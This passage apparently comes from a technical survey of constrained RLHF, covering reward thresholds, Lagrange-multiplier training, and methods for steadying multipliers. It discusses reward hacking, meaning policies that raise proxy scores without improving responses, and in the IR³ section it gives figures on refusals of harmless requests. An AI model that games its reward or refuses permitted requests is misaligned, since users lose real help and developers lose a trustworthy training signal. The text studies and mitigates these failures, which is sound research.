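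On held-out items from several collections of human ratings, the two-term forecast was more accurate than one using $A$ alone. But the tests only went up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and in an experiment with actual training the gain was about half of what the idealized calculation gave. A negative $B$ means only that the gains have begun to slow. It gives the formula a peak, but Choi and colleagues warn against reading that peak as the point where quality will fall. The method can therefore justify some gentle optimization but cannot locate a proxy point.

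### Thresholds chosen on other grounds

Several recent methods set thresholds without checking where a reward stops tracking quality. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) measures the gap in average helpfulness score between the reference policy and a greedy policy, and requires the trained policy to close 70 percent of it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) tries several limits on a harm score and chooses 1.495, which gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by two automatic models.

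*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4's judgments to choose a reward threshold. The study generated 20 responses per prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them with a reward model and sorted the scores, which ranged from −36 to 0, into six equal bins. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, which made −12 a reasonable minimum.

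A minimum of this kind reflects how much of a quality developers want, whereas a proxy point estimates how far they can trust the score. The two can conflict. If the helpfulness score stops tracking quality halfway between the reference policy's score and the greedy policy's, a minimum set at 70 percent of that gap forces the policy to overoptimize.

### Whether one threshold can serve every prompt

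Moskovitz and colleagues applied each threshold to an average over all prompts. For a learned reward model, the same score can mean different things on different prompts, because the usual training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 3 points to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not make a score of 5 on a recipe comparable with a score of 5 on a legal question. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) rejects a fixed reward threshold for this reason and uses a separate benchmark for each prompt.

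The most direct study of prompt-specific limits is in image generation. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores differed widely between prompts. They argue that using a single target for all prompts causes overoptimization. If a prompt's target is higher than any good image can score, the model can approach it only by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

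Their formal version of this argument is weaker than it sounds. It concerns the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

where $C$ is the shared target and $R_k(x)$ is the score of image $x$ on reward $k$. Since $C$ is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient, and minimizing this loss simply raises the weighted sum without limit on every prompt. The argument applies with more force to a constraint that makes training stop at a shared value, which Ba and colleagues did not test.

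The method estimates the limits from 50 images per prompt. It finds the *Pareto frontier*, the images for which no other image scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Training then moves new images toward the frontier for their prompt. Every 100 steps, an AI model also inspects the images and removes any reward that has begun to distort them.

Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four rewards. CLIP and ICT score how well an image fits its prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preference. The table shows how often the trained model's image beat the original model's on several rewards at once.

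| Training method | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with a shared target (four sets of weights) | 26.2–29.5% | 12.4–13.4% |
| Weighted sum with a limit for each prompt | 29.8% | 13.7% |
| Separate limit for each reward and prompt | 28.3% | 10.8% |
| Full method | 48.0% | 17.1% |

Prompt-specific limits alone made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came from the other parts of the method, including dropping HPS and CLIP during training. The full method ended training on ICT and HP, the same two rewards that the first column measures. Human evaluators preferred the full method's images in 80 percent of comparisons with a weighted sum that used a shared target, and in 73 and 69 percent of comparisons with the two simpler methods that used prompt-specific limits. The smaller margins suggest that the limits helped somewhat, though the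 evaluators did not compare the simpler methods directly.

The limits are also only estimates, because the best of 50 images shows what the model can already do, and a better-trained model might legitimately score higher.

Ba and colleagues also checked whether reward statistics could replace a judgment of quality during training. In one case, human experts saw HPS begin to distort the images at step 200, but the averages and spreads of the scores did not clearly change at that step. The KL divergence of the score distributions jumped for all four rewards at once, so it did not single out HPS.

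*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates a different threshold for each prompt. It replaces the learned reward with a fixed bonus $B$ for responses above the threshold and nothing for those below. The best threshold equals the average learned reward that the policy achieves after optimizing for this bonus, and a simple numerical search can find it from samples of the original model's responses. Suppose a model gives an answer with a learned reward of 1 in 90 percent of cases and an answer with a learned reward of 2 in the rest. With a bonus of 3 and a KL coefficient of 1, the better answer's share rises to 69 percent, so the average learned reward, and therefore the threshold, is 1.69. This calculation assumes that the learned reward is what users want, so it does not find a proxy point, where the reward stops tracking quality. Only the size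 of the bonus protects against overoptimization, by limiting how far the policy can move.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared a fixed limit on the reward with one that varies by prompt. Capping the reward at a fixed value, such as 5.0, reduced overoptimization in PPO training of Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. Their preferred method replaces the reward $r$ with $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Subtracting $r_{\text{ref}}$ cancels any constant that the reward model adds to all scores for that prompt. A response 3 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.95, and one 6 points above gets 0.998, so raising the score further adds little.

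After one pass through the training data, the policy trained with the sigmoid reward beat the starting model in 70.8 percent of comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3, adjusted for length. The policy trained with the original reward won 0.1 percent. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average did no better than the original reward, perhaps because the upper limit rises with the policy's own scores. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO than with PPO.

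Fu and colleagues also found that quality stayed high around the point where the transformed reward leveled off, so a developer could stop training there without repeated evaluations. They had DeepSeek-V3 compare answers throughout training to establish this, and a developer with a different reward model would have to repeat that check before using the leveling off to decide when to stop.

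## How does training hold each reward at its threshold?

A fixed weight pushes a reward upward just as strongly when the policy is well past the threshold as when it is far below. Holding a reward at its threshold requires a weight that depends on the current score, which constrained reinforcement learning provides. After measuring the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues applied this method to the two rewards in their dialogue experiment, METEOR and intent.

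### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

The formal setting is a *constrained Markov decision process*. In language generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds one more token. One reward, $r_0$, serves as the objective. The others, $r_1$ to $r_N$, each have a threshold $\theta_i$. If $v_i$ is the average total of reward $i$ over the policy's responses, the problem is

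$$\max_\pi\; v_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i \ge \theta_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

A developer can also reverse an inequality to set a ceiling, or replace it with an equality to set an exact target.

Because the constraints apply to averages, the solution may have to be random, whereas an ordinary reward-maximization problem always has a solution that gives the same response to a prompt every time. For example, if a response's intent score is either 0 or 1 and the average score on one prompt must equal 0.48, the policy has to match the intent with probability 0.48.

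The usual method moves the constraints into the objective, each with its own Lagrange multiplier $\mu_i$:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{\mu \ge 0}\;\; v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

The minimum over $\mu$ enforces the constraints. If a policy falls short of a threshold, $v_i - \theta_i$ is negative, and raising $\mu_i$ can make the expression arbitrarily low. If the policy meets every threshold, no choice of multipliers can bring the expression below $v_0$. Maximizing this minimum therefore selects the policy with the highest $v_0$ among those that meet every threshold.

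Training alternates between two updates. While the multipliers stay fixed, the policy trains on the combined reward $r_0 + \sum_i \mu_i r_i$, an ordinary weighted sum. The thresholds have no direct effect on this step, since changing the policy cannot change $\mu_i\theta_i$. Each multiplier then moves according to how far its reward is from the threshold:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - v_i)\big)$$

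where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the threshold for intent is 0.48, its multiplier is 1.00 and $\eta$ is 0.5. If the average intent score is 0.42, the multiplier rises to 1.03, and the next policy update puts slightly more emphasis on intent. If the average later reaches 0.50, each update lowers the multiplier by 0.01. The developer chooses thresholds and training finds the weights, although the weights can overshoot and oscillate on the way.

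### One training step

Moskovitz and colleagues combined advantages instead of rewards. They estimated an advantage for each reward separately and then mixed them:

$$A_{\text{mixed}} = \Big(N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\Big) A_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i A_i, \qquad w_i = \sigma(\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ can be any number, and the logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, so a run of noisy estimates cannot push it to an extreme value. Raising the weight on a constrained reward lowers the weight on the objective. With a single constraint, the ratio of its weight to the objective's is $e^{\mu_1}$, which can still be any positive number even though the weights are bounded.

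In the main experiments the objective was to stay close to the reference policy, which makes three rewards in all. One round of training went as follows:

1. The policy wrote the next utterance for 1,280 stretches of dialogue.
2. The algorithm scored each utterance on METEOR and intent and recorded how far each token's probability had moved from the reference policy.
3. For every token, it estimated three advantages, one per reward, each with its own value function.
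4. Taking 64 utterances at a time, it mixed the three advantages with the current weights, updated the policy by PPO's clipped rule and updated the value functions.
5. After each batch, it compared the average rewards with the thresholds and adjusted the multipliers.

In each round, the algorithm made five passes over the 1,280 utterances before generating new ones. These passes updated the policy and the multipliers 100 times per round, and a run of 128,000 steps had 100 rounds.

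The separate value functions are useful because the weights keep changing, and a value function trained on the combined reward would go out of date with each change. Value estimates are unreliable early in training and can make the policy appear to meet a threshold when it doesn't. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore measured violations using the actual rewards for sampled utterances.

A change in the weights can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a token has an advantage of −0.2 on closeness to the reference policy, 0.1 on METEOR and 0.3 on intent. While intent is below its threshold, the weights might be 0.5 for METEOR and 0.9 for intent, leaving 0.6 for closeness. The mixed advantage is −0.12 + 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.20, so training makes the token more likely. Once intent is above its threshold, its weight might fall to 0.1, leaving 1.4 for closeness. The token's mixed advantage is then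 −0.28 + 0.05 + 0.03 = −0.20, so training makes it less likely.

### Four ways to use the thresholds

Many PPO implementations already constrain the KL divergence while maximizing a sum of rewards with fixed weights. They raise the KL coefficient when the divergence exceeds a target and lower it when the divergence is below the target, so the coefficient behaves like a Lagrange multiplier.

Two of the methods that Moskovitz and colleagues tested, µ-PPO and ξ-PPO, reverse these roles by setting thresholds for the rewards and using the negative of the KL divergence as the objective. Once every reward has a target, training needs another criterion for choosing between policies that meet them all. Gao and colleagues had compared KL divergence to a resource that a policy uses to gain reward, and minimizing it achieves the required rewards with as little of that resource as possible. Without thresholds,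 this objective would leave the policy at the reference policy.

| Method | Objective | Condition on each reward | Did the rewards comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ-PPO | Lowest KL divergence | At least the threshold | Yes, approximately, but intent kept rising past its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Lowest KL divergence | Exactly the threshold | Yes, approximately |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards | At most the threshold | Yes |
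| PPO-SAT | Smallest weighted squared distance from the thresholds | None, since the distance is only a penalty | Not reported |

µ-PPO overshoots because, when a reward passes its threshold, it can only reduce that reward's weight toward zero. This stops pushing the reward up but does not push it down, and training on METEOR can still raise intent as a side effect. The pull toward the reference policy may or may not be strong enough to cancel that increase.

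ξ-PPO needs weights that can turn negative, because an exact target requires pressure in both directions. Moskovitz and colleagues replaced the logistic function with the hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative weight makes the policy lose by raising a reward that is already too high. The mixing formula keeps this downward pressure moderate. As one weight approaches −1, the weight on the KL objective is at least 2, so a negative weight is always less than half as large as the weight on staying close to the reference policy.

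All-PPO met its constraints, but this is a weak result because a policy that learned nothing and stayed below both thresholds would also meet them. Its objective also works against its constraints. In the plain Lagrangian, a reward with fixed weight $\alpha_i$ and a ceiling has a net weight of $\alpha_i - \mu_i$, so at $\mu_i = \alpha_i$ the policy has no incentive to move that reward either way. All-PPO had a lower evaluation score than µ-PPO and ξ-PPO, which Moskovitz and colleagues attributed to unstable training. ξ-PPO scored slightly higher than µ-PPO.

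PPO-SAT has no learned weights. It gives the policy the reward

$$r_{\text{SAT}} = -\sum_i \alpha_i\,(r_i - \theta_i)^2$$

and the developer still has to choose each $\alpha_i$. The formula also has a flaw when a reward can only be 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.48, an utterance that matches the intent costs $(1 - 0.48)^2 = 0.27$ and one that misses it costs $(0 - 0.48)^2 = 0.23$. If the penalty applies to each utterance, as the formula implies, the cheapest policy never matches the intent at all. A penalty on the distance between the average and 0.48 would avoid this.

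### The ideal solution

When the objective is to minimize KL divergence, the best possible policy has a simple form. For one prompt, the problem is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that minimize

$$\sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi(y)\, r_i(y) \ge \theta_i \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

Give each reward floor a multiplier $\mu_i \ge 0$ and the last condition a multiplier $\nu$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

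$$\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1 - \sum_i \mu_i r_i(y) + \nu = 0$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\Big(\sum_i \mu_i r_i(y)\Big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its weighted rewards. A reward that ends above its floor has a multiplier of zero and drops out. If the floors apply to averages over many prompts, the same multipliers serve every prompt and only $Z$ differs.

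A reward of 0 or 1 makes the multiplier easy to calculate. Suppose 30 percent of the reference policy's responses succeed and the floor is 48 percent. Reweighting multiplies the odds of success by $e^{\mu}$, so

$$\mu = \log\frac{0.48}{0.52} - \log\frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 0.77$$

Every successful response becomes 1.6 times as likely, and every failure becomes 0.74 times as likely. Relative probabilities don't change among the successes or among the failures. The KL divergence is 0.071. With one constraint, a multiplier of 0.77 gives the reward a weight of 0.43 and the KL objective a weight of 0.57 in the mixed advantage.

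The alternating updates approach this value gradually. If $\mu$ starts at 0 with a step size of 1, and the policy adjusts fully after each change, $\mu$ rises to 0.18, 0.32 and 0.43 in the first three updates. The increases get smaller as the success rate nears 48 percent.

Maximizing $\sum_i w_i v_i$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, with fixed weights $w_i$, leads to the same family of policies: exponential reweightings, with $w_i/\beta$ in place of $\mu_i$. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) proves this equivalence for a single reward. In the ideal case, then, fixed weights can produce any policy that thresholds can, but the developer has to know different things in advance. If the reference policy succeeded 40 percent of the time instead of 30, a fixed multiplier of 0.77 would raise the rate to 59 percent, whereas a floor of 48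 percent would lower the multiplier to 0.33.

Even when both averages meet their floors, a high score on one reward can still offset a low score on the other within a single response, because the constraints apply only to averages and the exponent in the formula is still a weighted sum.

Before the result was used with reward models, *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) used it to steer GPT-2. In the paper's example, every text must be about sports and half of the texts must mention a female character. A requirement on every text needs an infinite multiplier, which amounts to discarding the texts that fail it. In the binary case above, a floor of 99 percent would already need a multiplier of 5.4.

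Khalifa and colleagues calculated the multipliers before training the policy. They sampled texts from the original model, weighted each by its exponential factor, and adjusted the multipliers until the weighted averages matched the targets. If 300 of 1,000 samples succeed, a multiplier of 0.77 gives each success a weight of about 2.15, so successes make up $646/1{,}346$, or 48 percent, of the total weight. They then trained a policy to imitate the reweighted model. This method separates finding the multipliers from the harder task of training, but it depends on the original model producing enough texts that meet the requirement. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) also trains a model toward the reweighted distribution that satisfies its constraints, and *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) extends the idea from a single statistic to many features of the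 text.

### Different policies with the same reward

The main objection to this approach is that an average reward does not determine a policy. Many policies can have the same score, and some of them write much better than others. In the binary example, suppose the successful replies include thoughtful ones and stock phrases that happen to match the intent. Two policies can both reach 48 percent:

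| Type of reply | Reference policy | Policy with the lowest KL divergence | Another policy at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtful, matches the intent | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| Stock phrase, matches the intent | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| Does not match the intent | 70% | 52% | 52% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.071 | 0.134 |

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested constrained training on larger models. The policy, Alpaca-7B, had 7 billion parameters. A gold reward model, based on Llama3-8B and trained on 57,000 preference pairs, stood in for true quality. They relabeled 30,000 examples with the gold model and used them to train proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They located the proxy point as Moskovitz and colleagues had, repeated the procedure several times and used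 the most conservative value as the threshold.

Constrained training kept the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Dai and colleagues concluded that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to show when overoptimization begins. Constrained PPO also had the least stable response lengths of the methods they compared.

Other measurements in the study suggest why the same proxy score can correspond to different levels of quality. Dai and colleagues sorted responses by whether they contained tokens that were very unlikely in the reward model's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model 72 to 76 percent of the time when comparing a response without such tokens to one from the original model, but only 58 to 62 percent of the time when the response contained them. The share of responses containing these tokens grew during ordinary PPO training. A policy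 can therefore hold its proxy reward steady while producing more responses for which that reward is much less reliable.

Unlike the original method, the test used only one reward model, so it doesn't show how several constraints work together. The main text describes a limit that keeps the reward below the threshold, but the appendix specifies ξ-PPO, which aims for the threshold exactly. Large batches left few training steps, and the original hyperbolic tangent made the multiplier respond too slowly, so Dai and colleagues clipped the multiplier between −1 and 1 instead. With one reward, the KL objective has a weight of 1 minus the multiplier. A clipped multiplier can reach exactly 1, which removes the KL objective and leaves nothing to hold the policy near the reference policy.

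A defender of the method can reply that the objective exists to choose among policies with equal rewards. In the table above, minimizing KL divergence rules out the policy that relies on stock phrases, because it is almost twice as far from the reference policy. Khalifa and colleagues give the general rule. If $p$ is the ideal policy and $c$ is any other policy that meets the same exact targets, then

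$$\mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the example, this is 0.134 = 0.063 + 0.071. The ideal policy is unique, and every other policy at the thresholds has an added penalty for its distance from the ideal one.

On this view, a changing gold reward is partly expected. After ξ-PPO reaches the threshold, the policy should keep changing to reduce the KL divergence while the reward stays at the threshold. A falling gold reward would be stronger evidence against the method if the divergence were also falling. Dai and colleagues tracked divergence for their own method and for ordinary KL penalties, but not for constrained PPO, so their results do not show whether the target was flawed or training failed to reach it.

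Even a policy that reached the target would inherit the proxy's mistakes. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generation, illustrates this with two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model. After reweighting, their relative probability depends only on the difference in proxy reward, so the worse output becomes more common if the proxy scores it higher. The same argument applies to the stock phrases above, which rise from 10 to 16 percent even in the ideal policy because the reward scores them the same as thoughtful replies.

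The problem is worse when a reward has no upper limit. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses score 0, 49 percent score 1, and the remaining 1 percent exploit a flaw in the reward model and score 5. The average is 0.54. If the floor is 1.0, the ideal multiplier is about 0.51. The ordinary good responses rise from 49 to 57 percent, but the flawed ones rise from 1 to 8.7 percent and account for 43 percent of the average reward. Minimizing KL divergence favors the flawed responses because moving a little probability to a very high score raises the average with little divergence. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* similarly warns that a policy can satisfy such an objective by concentrating on a narrow set of high-reward responses. METEOR and intent both lie between 0 and 1, so the dialogue experiment may have been an easier case than one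 with a learned reward model.

KL divergence is also an imperfect guide to where a reward model is reliable. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), staying near the initial policy keeps the proxy accurate but limits how much the policy can learn. Dai and colleagues' method assigns a very low value to tokens that are unlikely in the reward model's training data and leaves the values of other tokens alone. Its gold reward kept rising at KL divergences beyond those at which ordinary KL penalties had already failed. Combining a constraint with a KL objective therefore prevents needless drift by picking out one policy, but whether that policy is good still depends on the reward model's accuracy for the responses that gain probability.

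### Capping the part of a reward linked to hacking

A constraint can also limit only the part of a reward that encourages bad behavior. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score without improving its responses. The method is meant to repair a model that has already been through RLHF.

The first step is to work backward from the exponential formula to the reward. If RLHF reweighted the original model by the exponential of a reward, comparing the two models' responses should reveal that reward. Beigi and colleagues trained a network to identify a single RLHF response mixed in with four from the original model, and treated the network's score as the reconstructed reward. They then split each score into contributions from separate features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another network's internal activity with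 a small number of active features.

A set of 100 to 500 known examples of hacking shows which features to suspect. The method flags a feature if it raises the reward on these examples and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. In a test where the model had learned to write overly long answers, it flagged 22 features, associated with wordiness, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. The total contribution of the flagged features forms $R_{\text{hack}}$, and the rest forms $R_{\text{clean}}$. The constrained version of the method then solves

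$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{clean}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{hack}}] \le \epsilon$$

with $\epsilon$ usually at 10 to 20 percent of the level in the model under repair. A multiplier rises while the average exceeds this cap and falls when it is lower. Unlike a threshold at a proxy point, the cap leaves the useful part of the reward free to grow.

Beigi and colleagues compared the cap with training on $R_{\text{clean}}$ alone and with subtracting $R_{\text{hack}}$ with a fixed weight, two simpler uses of the same features. The first two columns of results come from a test with a gold reward model, the third from the test of overly long answers, and the last two from a test of excessive caution.

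| Training | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Clean reward only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Fixed penalty on hacking | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
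| Cap on hacking | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |

Most of the improvement came from finding the suspect features, since dropping them from the reward accounted for more than four fifths of the cap's gain in gold reward over PPO on the proxy. The fixed penalty did about as well as the cap, slightly better on four measures and slightly worse on one. The advantage of the cap is therefore that developers don't have to tune the strength of the penalty, though they still have to choose $\epsilon$.

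Beigi and colleagues state that the cap guarantees a low level of hacking once training converges, but they do not report whether the average of $R_{\text{hack}}$ stayed below $\epsilon$. Even if it did, the cap would cover only the kinds of hacking in the labeled examples, so a policy could still exploit other flaws.

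## Why do learned weights oscillate, and what steadies them?

A multiplier changes only after the policy misses the corresponding threshold, and the policy adjusts only after the multiplier changes, so each responds to an out-of-date value. By the time a score reaches its threshold, the multiplier has often risen enough to push the score past it.

### A cycle with the right average

Suppose the threshold for intent is 0.48 and the policy's intent score stays constant when the multiplier is 1.0. In each round, the score changes by 0.1 times the multiplier minus 1.0. The multiplier then changes by 10 times the score's shortfall from the threshold.

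| Round | Intent score | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 1.0 |

In round 2 the score is exactly right, but the multiplier is still 1.2, so the next update raises the score to 0.50. After six rounds both values are back where they started, and the cycle repeats. Over each cycle the score averages 0.48 and the multiplier 1.0, which are the correct values.

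The swings grow if the multiplier responds to the score from before the policy's latest update. In the example, the score then reaches 0.56 by round 4. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the general calculation for problems of this form. If the step size is $\alpha$ and the two variables are coupled with strength $s$, each simultaneous update multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2 s^2}$, which is always more than 1.

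Convergence guarantees usually cover only the average of all the policies produced during training. Using that average would mean keeping many copies of the model and picking one at random for each response. A hundred copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up 1,400 gigabytes. Some of the copies would also miss the threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) rules out the alternative of averaging a large model's parameters. A developer could compute this average, but a network's outputs do not change in proportion to its parameters, so the guarantee would not apply to the averaged model.

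Freezing the multiplier at its average does not solve the problem either. In the example, a policy that starts at 0.46 with a fixed multiplier of 1.0 stays at 0.46. Moskovitz and colleagues also caution that training with multipliers fixed at their optimal values may not reach the solution.

In one run of their dialogue experiment, All-PPO, which maximizes the rewards while keeping each below a ceiling, had multipliers and scores that swung widely throughout training. The swings are worse when a threshold lies in the middle of a reward's range, because the multiplier then has to balance at an intermediate value. A very easy threshold lets the multiplier settle at zero, and a very hard one can hold it at its maximum. All-PPO appeared to meet its constraints in curves averaged over five runs, but averaging can cancel out swings that happen at different times.

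### Damping the multiplier

Moskovitz and colleagues measure violations from actual rewards, and they also set the multiplier's momentum, the share of each update that carries over into the next, to only 0.1. If a multiplier has just risen by 0.2 and the shortfall then disappears, the multiplier still rises by another 0.18 with a momentum of 0.9, but by only 0.02 with a momentum of 0.1.

The logistic function that bounds each weight also slows its changes near the limits. The size of an update is proportional to the function's slope, which falls from 0.25 at a multiplier of 0 to 0.045 at 3. A weight at 0.95 therefore starts to fall at less than a fifth of the speed of a weight at 0.5.

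Control engineering offers a more direct remedy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, applied PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control to the multiplier in simulated robot tasks. For a reward with a floor, let $e_t$ be the shortfall at step $t$. The multiplier is then

$$\mu_t = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{s \le t} e_s + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})\Big)$$

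where the three $K$ values are constants that the developer chooses. The ordinary multiplier update is the middle term alone. It adds up past shortfalls, so it stays high until an equal amount of overshoot has cancelled them. The proportional term depends only on the current shortfall and disappears once the score reaches the threshold. The derivative term responds to the direction of change, and Stooke and colleagues counted only changes for the worse, so it never slows an improvement.

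Adding a proportional term with a constant of 10 to the example brings the multiplier down to 1.0 in round 2, when the score reaches 0.48, and both stay at those values. Whether the swings stop this quickly depends on the numbers chosen. If both variables change at half the speed, the swings instead shrink by about 13 percent a round. PID control also requires a developer to tune three constants instead of one step size.

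### Optimistic updates

An *optimistic* update assumes that the latest change in a gradient will continue. Instead of the current gradient $g_t$, it uses

$$g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1}) = 2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

The multiplier's gradient is the shortfall (up to sign), and the added differences sum to a term proportional to the current shortfall. The optimistic rule is therefore PID control with $K_P = K_I$ and $K_D = 0$, and it stops the oscillation in the example in the same way.

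ReLOAD, a 2023 method by Moskovitz and others, used optimistic updates so that the final policy would converge in constrained reinforcement learning, instead of only the average. Moskovitz and colleagues suggested it as a next step for language models. Li and colleagues developed a version for language models in February 2026. It keeps a current policy and multiplier, along with a prediction of each, and every round has four steps:

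1. Predict the next policy from the current one, using the previous predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier from the current one, using the scores of the previous predicted policy.
3. Update the current policy, using the new predicted multiplier.
4. Update the current multiplier, using the scores of the new predicted policy.

Li and colleagues prove that the final policy and multiplier approach the solution, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor $\rho < 1$ each round. The proof assumes bounded rewards, suitable step sizes, and at least one policy that satisfies every constraint by a positive margin. It also assumes that the reference policy gives every possible response some minimum probability. Language models satisfy this in principle, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, some responses of 100 tokens must have a probability below $10^{-450}$.

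The exact result applies if training can set the probability of every response separately. A neural network cannot do this, so for networks Li and colleagues prove only that the policy reaches a neighborhood of the best one the network can represent. They also assume that small changes in the parameters cause small changes in log probabilities, and that each update has limited error. The bound on the neighborhood's size is the error term for a single update multiplied by $2/(1-\rho)$, so slow convergence magnifies the error. At $\rho = 0.99$, the multiplier is 200.

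The first test had one prompt and two responses. The first response earned a reward of 1 and the second earned 0, but the constraint allowed the first response at most 30 percent of the time. The reference policy produced it 30 percent of the time, so the best policy was the reference policy, with a multiplier of 1. Ordinary updates moved away from this solution, while optimistic updates converged to it.

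The order of the updates also affects stability. Near the solution, with the same step sizes, the swings grow by about 2 percent a step if the policy and the multiplier both update from old values, but shrink by about 1.5 percent a step if the multiplier updates from the new policy. A developer can therefore remove some of the instability by updating the multiplier with scores from the new policy.

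The second test used Alpaca-7B, about 27,000 training prompts, and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and ended with higher average scores on both reward models, while safety deteriorated under ordinary updates. This shows that optimistic updates tolerate large steps better, but it does not show that they beat ordinary updates with well-chosen step sizes. The final scores came from the same two reward models used in training. The implementation was also simpler than the algorithm in the proof, since it trained the policy with standard PPO and applied the optimistic rule only to the logarithm of the multiplier.

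### A fixed penalty for violations

Pandit and colleagues remove the learned multiplier altogether. Their method builds on Safe RLHF, which uses a multiplier to keep a learned harm score, or cost, below a limit. They replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R - \lambda \max(0,\; J_C - d)$$

Here $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ the average cost, $d$ the limit and $\lambda$ a constant. In training, the penalty switches on or off depending on each batch's average cost.

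This removes the multiplier's delay, but the switching can cause its own oscillations. In the intent example, suppose the weight is 2.0 when the score is below 0.48 and zero otherwise. The score jumps from 0.46 to 0.56, falls back to 0.46, and the cycle repeats. Smaller policy updates shrink these swings, but a larger penalty makes the upward ones bigger.

The claim that the method is certifiable rests on a theorem. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the optimal policy is supposed to exceed the cost limit by at most $\epsilon$. But the proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a nonnegative average reward. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, so that $\lambda$ is 10. One response is exactly at the limit and has a reward of −1. The only other response exceeds the limit by 0.15 and has a reward of 1. After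 a penalty of 1.5, the second response is worth −0.5, which is still more than the first, so the optimal policy exceeds the limit by 0.15 rather than at most 0.1. Doubling the required $\lambda$ to $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$ fixes the theorem.

Even the corrected theorem gives little assurance at the settings Pandit and colleagues used. Their cost score runs from 0 to 1, and they set $\lambda$ to 20. If rewards can be as large as 20, the original theorem permits an excess of 1, the whole range of the cost score. The theorem also applies to the best possible policy, which PPO may not find, and it limits only average cost.

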